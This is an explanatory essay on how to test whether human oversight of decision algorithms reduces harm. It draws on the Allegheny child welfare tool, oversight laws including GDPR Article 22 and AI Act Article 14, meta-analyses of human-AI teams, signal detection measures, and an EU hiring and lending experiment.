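# Testing whether human oversight of algorithms works before rules rely on it

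## What oversight rules require and why their effect is in doubt

Human oversight of an algorithm means assigning a person to monitor it and intervene to reduce the harm it may do. Many laws and policies let a public body or a company use an algorithm in serious decisions, such as who gets bail, a loan or a visit from child protection, only if someone oversees the algorithm. This condition protects people only if the overseer catches a good share of the algorithm's mistakes without adding worse ones. Researchers can test whether this happens, but the policies seldom cite any such test.

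In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child welfare hotline take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator to the family. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses public records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied how the workers used it up to the end of 2017. Workers had also heard the call, could open the underlying records, and were free to decide against the score. When the model put a child's risk of removal from the home at 18 or above, the screen showed a "mandatory" investigation, though the worker could still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

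The hotline worker is the *overseer*, the person responsible for oversight. In other settings the overseer is a judge, a doctor or a recruiter. An *override* is a decision by the overseer that departs from the algorithm's output. Overseers can err in two opposite ways. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output with too little independent checking. A worker shows it by closing a case because the score is low, without looking at a file full of warning signs (an error of omission), or by sending an investigator because the score is high, although the file contradicts it (an error of commission). *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's output even when following it would give better results, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. As De-Arteaga and colleagues note, most work on automation bias comes from cockpits, control rooms and medical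 diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the right answer on the spot. Algorithm aversion appears mainly in forecasting, where the right answer isn't yet knowable. A rise in overrides could reflect less automation bias or more algorithm aversion, so it does not by itself show that oversight has improved.

A software fault gave the researchers an unplanned test. It fed the model some wrong inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. They did not follow the scores blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of those where the score was too low and in around 30% of the rest. They overrode 34% of all "mandatory" labels and 43% of those shown by mistake.

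The workers went along with 57% of the mistaken labels. The corrected score is only what the model would have produced from proper inputs, not the correct answer to the case (the *ground truth*). A family with an inflated score may still have needed a visit, so the 57% is not a failure rate. The workers still had access to the raw records and had learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think both advantages mattered.

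### Three kinds of oversight policy

When critics worried that the tool would make the decisions, the county replied that supervisors had "full discretion over call screening decisions". Governments often give this kind of answer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 documents from around the world that require or advise human oversight of public sector algorithms. They are 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American risk tools in criminal justice and child welfare. Green sorted them by the phrase each relies on.

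Twenty laws and bills restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which many countries have since followed. Argentina, Kenya and South Africa forbid such decisions by default. Brazil and Uganda allow them but require protections for the person affected. Twelve of the twenty include a right to have a human review the decision afterwards. Green objects that these rules miss most of the cases that cause public alarm, since in courts and child welfare offices a person already makes the final decision. An agency that fully automates its decisions can avoid the rules by adding someone to approve the outputs without scrutiny. The right to a later review helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and only after the harm has begun.

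Another fourteen documents require human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a human to make the final decision wherever a federal decision is likely to have a high impact. Ten of the fourteen concern the American risk tools, including the ruling in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). There the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences and is pointless if it isn't allowed to change any.

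The remaining seven policies call for "meaningful" human input, to prevent people from rubber-stamping the algorithm's output. A Washington State law on facial recognition uses the word, as does British and European guidance on the GDPR. None of the seven defines it precisely, but together they suggest that the overseer must have the authority and competence to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. These policies are the most demanding, and their success is the hardest to verify from a written procedure.

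The counts are a better guide to the range of approaches than to how common each one is, because Green found the documents through searches, press reports and academic literature, and a quarter of them come from two American fields of use. Reliance on human reviewers has continued since then. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in American government, from the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence to new state laws.

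### Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR

Green knew the European Union's AI Act as a proposal. It is now law, and its Article 14 spells out what an overseer must be able to do in more detail than "meaningful" ever did. The article covers "high-risk" systems. Some count as high-risk because of their use, in fields that Annex III of the Act lists, such as education, hiring and credit scoring. Others are products, or safety components of products, under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, obliges the provider (the company that develops the system) to design it so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must put overseers in a position to:

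- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article names as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system, by a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

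At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for police, migration, border control and asylum.

Every item on the list concerns the overseer's position, and none sets a share of errors the overseer must catch. A provider could therefore read the second item as a duty only to print a warning about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, reject that reading. They argue that the word "effectively" makes effectiveness the legal standard, and that the requirement becomes meaningless if a provider never assesses whether its warnings have made overseers aware of the bias.

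They also see a problem in how the Act divides responsibility. The provider has the duty concerning awareness of automation bias, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls workload, training and the social setting, which also contribute to the bias. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention the bias. Article 14 does not mention algorithm aversion either. Laux and Ruschemeier take this omission as a sign that lawmakers worried less about overseers wrongly rejecting outputs than about them wrongly accepting outputs. A provider might then find it safest to design for too many overrides, which would harm the people whose cases are wrongly overridden.

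None of these duties binds anyone yet. Under an EU amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). According to the amendment's preamble, compliance was heavier than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

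Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, sets a different test. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" when that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. On its wording, the test is only whether a human took part. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) explains the difference with a gate and a switch. A clerk who must click "approve" before any decision goes out is a gate, and the clerk's involvement means the process is not solely automated, even if the clerk never reads a file. A switch is a person outside the process who watches it and can change its course. Article 14 requires a switch that works, which the clerk's click does not provide.

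Courts and regulators have narrowed the gap somewhat. European data protection authorities hold that adding a token human does not exempt a decision from Article 22. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA*, a case about a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's final decision depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. Even on this wider reading, whether Article 22 applies depends on how much the human influenced the decision, and a human with a lot of influence may still make the decision worse.

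### The evidence in 2022

Drawing on what was known in 2022, Green argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. Many studies had found automation bias in both experts and lay people, even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. In experiments with predictive algorithms, people judged the quality of outputs badly, discounting accurate recommendations and relying on inaccurate ones. Algorithmic advice could still make their predictions more accurate, but they were typically wrong about when to depart from it. The usual remedies also fell short, since explanations sometimes raised people's trust in a recommendation even when it was incorrect, and making a model's workings visible left people less able to detect its errors.

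Evidence from working institutions also mostly suggested that people oversee algorithms poorly. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but commonly to detain people whom the tool recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Some of this evidence is open to dispute, since a judge who detains someone with a low score may be considering factors the score leaves out, and Green acknowledged Allegheny County as an exception. Green called how far better design and training could improve oversight "an open empirical question", and wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before adopting an algorithm. The following sections test the pessimistic conclusion, using newer evidence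 where it exists.

Human oversight can be tested in several ways, which differ greatly in cost. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a range from checklists, which are cheap but can pass oversight that does not work, to empirical studies, which measure performance but require money and expertise and may not carry over to another setting. Once a tester has defined success, laboratory experiments can compare people's decisions with and without an algorithm before an agency adopts it. Testers can also plant errors, deliberately showing overseers wrong outputs to see how many they catch, and run experiments that compare different ways of arranging oversight. Field trials and accidents like the fault in Allegheny County show what happens when the decisions are real. Organisations also produce evidence through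 override records, which log who changed an output, when and why, and impact assessments, which state a system's risks and safeguards, usually before the organisation adopts it. In an audit, someone outside the team that runs the system examines it and its use against stated criteria.

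## What it means for oversight to work

Human oversight works if it leaves less harm than there would have been without it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) gives a similar definition, which 20 researchers drew up after a 2025 seminar on the subject. It judges oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm from the system's operation. A test also has to count the harm that the overseer adds, for example by overriding a correct output, because otherwise an overseer who rejected every output would get a perfect score.

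Studies often measure something narrower than harm. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies, in which researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. Counting errors is a fair substitute for measuring harm only if the errors are roughly equally harmful.

### The two baselines

To say that oversight leaves less harm, a tester needs a *baseline* to compare it with. Comparing it with the algorithm alone shows whether the person improves on the algorithm (the *oversight question*), while comparing it with the person alone shows whether the algorithm improves on the person (the *decision-aid question*). In *Human Oversight Done Right*, the economist Walter (2023) describes the simplest test of oversight as comparing actual outcomes under oversight with those that would have followed without human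 intervention.

The two questions can have opposite answers. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases, in a hospital whose doctors are right in 80%. In 1,000 yes/no cases, the tool alone makes 100 errors and the doctors alone make 200. Suppose a doctor reviews every output and corrects 40 of the 100 wrong ones, but also reverses 45 (5%) of the 900 right ones. The final decisions then contain 60 missed errors and 45 new ones, or 105 in all, which is five more than the tool makes alone.

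That is 95 fewer errors than the doctors make alone, so the tool is a very good decision aid. It is also five more than the tool makes alone, so by this count the oversight has failed. A hospital could truthfully advertise the 95 fewer errors without ever calculating the five extra ones. The decision-aid question is the useful one for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool. But a rule that allows an algorithm *because* a person oversees it relies on the person making the algorithm safer, and only answering the oversight question shows whether that happens.

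### Three rising standards

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last:

- **Handover.** The person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. This requires enough awareness of the situation to take control safely.
- **Error detection.** The person recognises inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. Success depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether this overseer can detect them, and whether the available interventions work.
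- **Synergy.** The person relies on the system when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, up to the point where the two together outperform either alone.

The doctor in the example could meet the handover standard, since a doctor who is right 80% of the time is a useful replacement when the tool breaks down. But handover doesn't help when the tool is running normally and gives a wrong answer. The doctor catches 40% of the wrong outputs, but the framework sets no pass mark for error detection. The doctor clearly misses the synergy standard, because 105 errors are more than 100.

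Synergy is a stricter standard than effective oversight, because the human and the tool together have to do better than either one alone. Suppose the doctors alone made 50 errors, the tool alone made 100 and the two together made 70. Oversight would reduce the tool's errors by 30, but the hospital would do even better without the tool.

### How often people and algorithms do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the algorithm alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the paper expressed every result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and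 0.8 large.

On average, combinations of people and algorithms did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the people or the algorithm alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07).

Testing whether oversight works requires comparing the human-algorithm combination with the algorithm alone. The supplement to *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* reports this comparison. On average, adding a person had an effect of 0.30, but the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62, so the effect could be zero. When people outperformed the algorithm, adding them improved performance greatly (*g* = 2.20), but when the algorithm was better, as in 249 of the 370 results, adding a person made performance worse (*g* = −0.53). An agency has most reason to adopt an algorithm when it outperforms the staff, and in those cases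 giving a human the final say tended to reduce performance.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the algorithm. They cite experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an algorithm that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the algorithm 69%, which was worse than the algorithm alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the algorithm 90%, which was better than either alone. These results fit the explanation, but the experiments did not test it directly.

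The type of task also mattered. Combinations did worse than the better partner alone on decision tasks (*g* = −0.27), the usual setting for oversight. On creative tasks, such as writing, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19) but could have been due to chance.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later update, covers generative AI. It uses AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the results, and repeats the process as new studies appear. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI alone. The other 91% can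 show that AI helps people, but not that people make AI safer.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. The estimate for synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither clearly differed from zero. When the algorithm also explained its outputs, the estimates were further apart, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

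No experiment in the set deliberately varied feedback, so something else about the studies that provided it may explain the difference. The objection still limits what the averages can show, because they describe beginners who weren't told how their cases turned out. An experienced overseer who regularly gets that feedback might do better. Other overseers, such as a hotline worker who closes a case and hears nothing more about it, may be no better placed than the participants. The results also varied enormously between experiments, far more than chance would produce. The averages are therefore a good reason to test a particular arrangement, but a poor basis for predicting how well it will work.

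### When some errors cost more than others

If all errors are equally harmful, the doctor's five extra errors count against oversight. If some errors are more harmful than others, oversight reduces total harm when the 40 corrections prevent more harm than the 45 wrongful reversals cause. For that to happen, the average correction must prevent more than 45/40, or 1.125, times as much harm as the average wrongful reversal causes.

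Take the same numbers in a child welfare office, where an algorithm decides which reports to investigate. Suppose that missing a child in danger does ten times as much harm as a needless visit. Overseers could then produce the same 105 errors in two very different ways:

- They send investigators to 40 children in danger whom the algorithm had missed, and to 45 families who did not need a visit. This prevents 400 units of harm and causes 45, a net gain of 355.
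- They cancel 40 needless visits, and also 45 visits to children who are in danger. This prevents 40 units of harm and causes 450, a net loss of 410.

Accuracy is 89.5% in both cases, so a tester has to record the direction of every change as well as the number of changes. Someone also has to decide, preferably before seeing the results, how much worse one kind of error is than another. That is a value judgement, and a family facing a needless investigation may disagree with the agency about it.

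Whether oversight helps also depends on how accurate the algorithm is. Suppose again that errors are equally harmful, and that the overseer still corrects 40% of wrong outputs and reverses 5% of right ones. If the algorithm is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, the overseer corrects 80 errors and adds 40, so oversight helps. If it is wrong in only 50, the overseer corrects 20 errors and adds about 48, so oversight does harm. Oversight breaks even when the algorithm's error rate is about 11%. An update that makes the algorithm more accurate can therefore cause helpful oversight to become harmful, even if the overseer's behaviour stays the same.

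### Sensitivity and the threshold for overriding

An overseer can let an error through because it is hard to see, or because they are reluctant to act on a suspicion. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate these causes with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell a signal (here, an error in the algorithm's output) from background noise. *Sensitivity* is how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from right ones. *Response bias* is how readily the overseer reports an error given the same evidence. A cautious overseer needs stronger evidence before overriding an output than an eager one does.

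Both can be calculated from two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, here 0.40. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of right outputs that the overseer overrides, here 0.05. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formulas for sensitivity (*d′*) and the threshold (*c*):

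$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives −0.25 for 0.40 and −1.64 for 0.05. The doctor's sensitivity is therefore −0.25 + 1.64 = 1.39, and the threshold is half of 0.25 + 1.64, or about 0.95. A sensitivity of zero would mean that the doctor overrides right and wrong outputs equally often. A positive threshold means that the doctor is reluctant to override, and a negative one means that the doctor is eager to.

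With sensitivity fixed, a lower threshold for overriding catches more errors but also spoils more right outputs. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how harmful it is to miss an error or spoil a right output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* expresses the threshold as the number of times more likely the evidence must be if the output is wrong than if it is right. When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this ratio should equal the number of right outputs divided by the number of wrong ones, which here is 900/100, or 9. The doctor overrides at a ratio of about 3.7, which is too low.

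The table shows what four overseers with different thresholds would do in the 1,000 cases. All but the one who never overrides have the doctor's sensitivity of 1.39. The calculation assumes the strength of the evidence follows a normal curve, with the same spread for right and wrong outputs. The last column gives the total harm if leaving a wrong output in place is ten times as bad as reversing a right one.

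| Overseer | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs reversed | Errors in final decisions | Harm if a missed error counts tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Very cautious (*c* = 1.58) | 19 | 10 | 91 | 820 |
| The doctor (*c* = 0.95) | 40 | 45 | 105 | 645 |
| Eager (*c* = −0.08) | 78 | 241 | 263 | 461 |

The very cautious overseer does best if all errors count equally, even though 81 of the 100 wrong outputs get through. In that case, training that only urged the doctor to override more often would make the results worse. But if a missed error counts ten times as much as a wrong override, the eager overseer does best, despite reversing 241 correct outputs.

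Studies of how people use AI often report how accurate people were and how often they agreed with the system. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that neither measure shows whether the system's design has shifted people's threshold. It therefore recommends the signal detection measures, which separate such a shift from a change in people's ability to spot errors.

### Why unfair outputs are harder to detect

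Langer and colleagues use "error" for unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. An output is inaccurate if it conflicts with a fact, such as whether a scan shows bleeding. To call an output unfair, the tester first has to choose a standard of fairness, and reasonable standards conflict. Suppose that 40 of 100 applicants from one region are qualified for a job, and 20 of 100 from another. A system that invites 30 from each region treats the regions equally, but it has to turn away at least ten qualified people from the first region while it has room for every qualified person from the second. An overseer who flags this has either caught an error or raised a false alarm, depending on which standard the tester chose.

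Even with an agreed standard, the evidence may not be in the file the overseer is reading. Suppose a lender's algorithm wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy men and 20% of creditworthy women. Each rejection comes with a plausible reason, and nothing in a woman's file shows that a man with the same file would have got the loan. Even an overseer who knew the right answer for 20 creditworthy men and 20 creditworthy women would expect only two wrongful rejections among the men and four among the women. About a quarter of such batches would, by chance, contain no more wrongful rejections of women than of men. Among 1,000 of each, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, and the pattern is unmistakable. An overseer who reviews cases one at a time, however conscientious, may therefore be almost unable to detect this kind of unfairness.

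Gaube and colleagues therefore assign the task to "systemic" oversight, in which someone such as a developer looks at results collected over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign the system. They distinguish this from "real-time" oversight of single outputs. A test that only measures how well caseworkers catch individual errors would miss a failure of systemic oversight.

Overseers can also introduce unfairness. The EU Policy Lab (2024), a unit of the European Commission, tested 1,400 Italian and German professionals, who decided on job or loan applications after seeing fair or biased recommendations from an AI system. The professionals largely ignored the recommendations, in line with their own discriminatory preferences, such as a belief that some nationalities are more reliable than others. To test whether oversight makes decisions fairer, a tester has to compare each group's outcomes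 under the final decisions with what they would have been under the algorithm's outputs.

### Hard cases for the definition

Defining success as reduced harm works best under three conditions, each of which can fail: a test can establish the right answer, errors happen often enough to be counted, and everyone wants oversight for the same reason.

Without an agreed right answer, it is difficult to tell whether an overseer who accepts a system's recommendation is biased towards the machine or simply agrees with it. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system. The AI Act expects the provider to state how accurate the system should be, and an overseer can compare its performance with that figure. But the overseer must also protect fundamental rights, and they ask whether this means following the provider's idea of fairness or another one. The right answer may depend on which standard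 the overseer uses. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias.

That conclusion doesn't hold for tasks with checkable facts, where a tester can show overseers outputs already known to be wrong. Where the standard is in dispute, the tester can score the same decisions against each serious candidate. If oversight reduces harm under every standard, the dispute doesn't affect the verdict. If the verdict depends on the standard, the agency has to choose one before it can say whether its oversight works.

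If an algorithm makes no serious error for a year, its overseer never needs to intervene. Decisions are then the same with or without the overseer, so the measured benefit is zero, and the hit rate cannot be calculated because there were no errors to catch. The overseer may still have been valuable, as a lifeguard is in a summer when nobody gets into trouble. Baum and Laux argue that watching and deliberately not intervening changes what would have happened if an output had been defective, because the overseer would have stopped it.

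The same argument could be used to excuse an inattentive overseer, because the records of a year without a serious failure would look the same. The expected benefit of oversight is the chance of a serious failure, times the harm it would do, times the chance that this overseer would prevent it. If a dangerous failure has a 10% chance of happening in any year, nine years out of ten, on average, will give no direct evidence about the overseer. Testers then have to run a drill or introduce a deliberate error. They should also count any correct outputs that the overseer reversed during those years, since the reversals did harm when there was no serious failure to prevent.

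People may want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy, even if the human corrects nothing. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, says a human can give reasons for a decision, treat the person affected with dignity, take legal or moral responsibility, or usefully slow the system down. In-Mind's article adds that people expect to be able to ask a human for an explanation and perhaps change the human's mind.

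These purposes are legitimate, and an error count does not measure them. A benefits officer who listens to every claimant and explains every refusal may be worth having even if the result is five extra errors in 1,000. But each purpose calls for its own test. If the purpose is the right to be heard, the tester can check whether claimants reached the officer, whether the officer had the power to change the result, and whether new information ever did change it. If the purpose is accountability, the tester can check whether the officer knew enough and had enough control to be fairly held responsible for the decision. An agency can then weigh these benefits against the extra errors.

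Without tests of whether oversight works, the human may provide only reassurance. In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but evidence that the human reduces the risks is limited. Patients might trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even though the approval made it no more accurate. They might also expect an explanation that the doctor cannot give. These patients may be worse off than patients who know that nobody checked the diagnosis.

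Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a rival definition based on the overseer instead of the outcome. They also see reducing risk as the main aim of oversight, but they tie its effectiveness to what would make the overseer morally responsible: enough power over the system, enough understanding of the situation, and fitting intentions. An agency can check much of this before anything goes wrong, and a missing condition helps to explain why an arrangement fails. But the doctor in the example may meet all three conditions and still leave 105 errors where the tool alone would have left 100. That oversight would be effective under this definition but not under the outcome-based one. If a rule is meant to protect patients from wrong diagnoses, meeting the conditions does not make up for the extra errors.

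## Laboratory experiments before a system is adopted

In a laboratory experiment, people make the kind of decision that an algorithm would inform, but their decisions don't affect anyone's loan or liberty. An agency can therefore compare decisions made with and without the algorithm before using it on anyone. Suppose a lender wants its loan officers to oversee an algorithm that predicts which applicants will repay. A test of that oversight has six steps.

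1. *Choose the decision and its ground truth.* Old loans are a convenient source of cases, because the lender knows which borrowers repaid. It doesn't know whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so a test that uses only old loans leaves out the applicants it doubted most.
2. *Recruit overseers.* The best participants are the officers who will do the job, but they are few and their time is expensive.
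3. *Assign them at random.* One group sees only the applicants' files, while the other also sees the algorithm's predictions. If officers chose their own group, the more able ones might all choose the algorithm, and it would look more useful than it is.
4. *Pay for good decisions.* Payment gives participants a reason to try. It also tells them what to try for, so officers who earn money for each correct prediction will aim at accuracy and may ignore fairness.
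5. *Register the hypotheses in advance.* The researchers publish what they expect and which outcome they will compare before they collect any data. Otherwise they could measure ten outcomes and report only the one that came out well.
6. *Compare outcomes.* Comparing the two groups answers the decision-aid question. For the oversight question, the tester also needs the algorithm's own score on the same cases, which takes no extra participants.

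### Lay participants first, practitioners second

Green proposes running experiments like this in two rounds. Developers first study how lay people use the algorithm, because these experiments are quick and cheap enough to involve many participants. This lets developers identify problems in how people work with the algorithm and try several remedies. Developers and governments then test the most promising arrangement on practitioners to estimate what would happen in real use. Green accepts that a tester could go straight to practitioners, and expects the lay round to matter less as researchers learn more about how people and algorithms work together.

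Green's own work with the computer scientist Yiling Chen is a model for the round with laypeople. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), they recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to make predictions about loan applicants and defendants awaiting trial with the help of a risk score. Green and Chen varied how they presented the score and structured the task, and some versions improved the predictions. But in every version the workers misjudged both their own accuracy and the score's, failed to rely on the score more when it performed better, and responded to it in a biased way. An agency that got this result would know, before involving any judges, that a risk score and an instruction to use it with care were unlikely to be enough.

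The two-round approach assumes that lay people's mistakes are some guide to practitioners' mistakes. Some evidence supports this. The psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues showed doctors a set of patients whom an AI had classified by their sensitivity to a treatment. In one experiment, the doctors did not notice that the treatment was useless, even though patients healed equally often with and without it. According to the trade publication Digital Health Insights, they were no better at spotting the AI's classification errors than the lay participants in the team's earlier study. But experience may help, as it seems to have helped the hotline workers in Allegheny County. A poor result from lay people is therefore a reason to change the design and test it on practitioners, but it does not prove that practitioners will fail.

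### The hiring and lending experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested Italian and German professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the study first as a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and then at length in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

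The researchers first had 528 members of the public in the two countries act as applicants, in February 2023. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as possible, and the average was 61. Each also played a trust game, saying how many points they would pay back if a lender gave them 100 points that then grew to 300. The average was 108. The researchers therefore knew how every applicant would perform if hired and how much each would repay, including those the professionals later rejected.

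They used these results to train two AI systems for hiring and two for lending. The "fair" systems used age, education, income and an "interview score" for motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" systems also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The team had first tried a statistical correction for bias, but could not make it work for gender and nationality at once, so it left both out of the fair systems. This reduced accuracy from about 91.5% to 84.5%.

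That summer, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals chose between the applicants, 460 with no AI, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the generic one. Each professional first stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, then picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Those with an AI also saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told them how the system worked, whether following it could lead them to discriminate, and that they were free to ignore it.

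HR professionals earned four points for each sum that one of their chosen applicants got right, minus a wage of 100 points, and bankers received whatever one of their chosen applicants repaid. A hundred points were worth €4.30. Applicants earned money only if a professional chose them. The team made the choices affect real applicants because professionals may not care about applicants they know to be imaginary, and passing off imaginary applicants as real would break experimental economists' rule against deception.

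The professionals made little use of the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. This contradicted the hypothesis the team had registered in advance.

The table shows how well the chosen applicants did, and how well the applicants recommended by the AI would have done.

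| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the applicants bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Correct sums by the applicants HR professionals chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without an AI, the professionals did no better than if they had picked at random, and having an AI didn't improve their choices. They would have earned most by always following the generic AI. On performance, the AI therefore failed as a decision aid, and the professionals failed as overseers because their choices did worse than the AI's own recommendations. How much worse is uncertain, because the researchers trained the AI systems on the same 528 applicants the professionals saw and didn't test them on anyone else. This probably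 made the systems look better than they would have with new applicants.

### Gender and nationality

On average, professionals without an AI favoured women, although 51% of all the professionals had said they preferred men. Allowing for other characteristics, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over a man. An Italian had about a 47% chance of being chosen over a German, but this gap was statistically significant in only some of the analyses. Professionals also tended to choose applicants from their own country.

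The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI. The generic AI also moved choices towards men, but the two publications differ on how far. The conference paper reports that it turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. The main analysis in the 2025 report finds only a reduced preference for women overall, with a reversal among male professionals, but the report's own summary says that the generic AI introduced a bias against women.

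The publications' findings on nationality agree. The generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when working alone. The fair AI did not reduce German professionals' bias against Italians. Nationality was removed from the AI's inputs, but the professionals could still see it on the screen.

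The team also tested whether a fair AI might help a prejudiced person discriminate more effectively. Suppose a woman would score 7 at a job and a man 6, and an employer will hire the man unless the woman is at least 2 points better. With an AI that predicts both scores perfectly, the employer sees a gap of 1 and hires the man. Without it, the employer has to guess, and might put the woman at 8 and the man at 5, and hire her. This effect did not appear in the experiment. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

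### How far the result reaches

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight was not enough to prevent discrimination and could even make it worse. But the professionals' task was to choose applicants who would perform well. Nobody asked them to watch the AI for discrimination, and they earned nothing for preventing it. Because gender and nationality helped to predict performance among these applicants, a banker who ignored the generic AI in order to be fair could expect to lose money. The loss was small, since following every recommendation would have earned a banker about 43 cents more on average, and an HR professional about 84 cents more. The professionals were also asked whether performance or a fair chance for everyone mattered more to them, and on average they gave the two almost equal weight.

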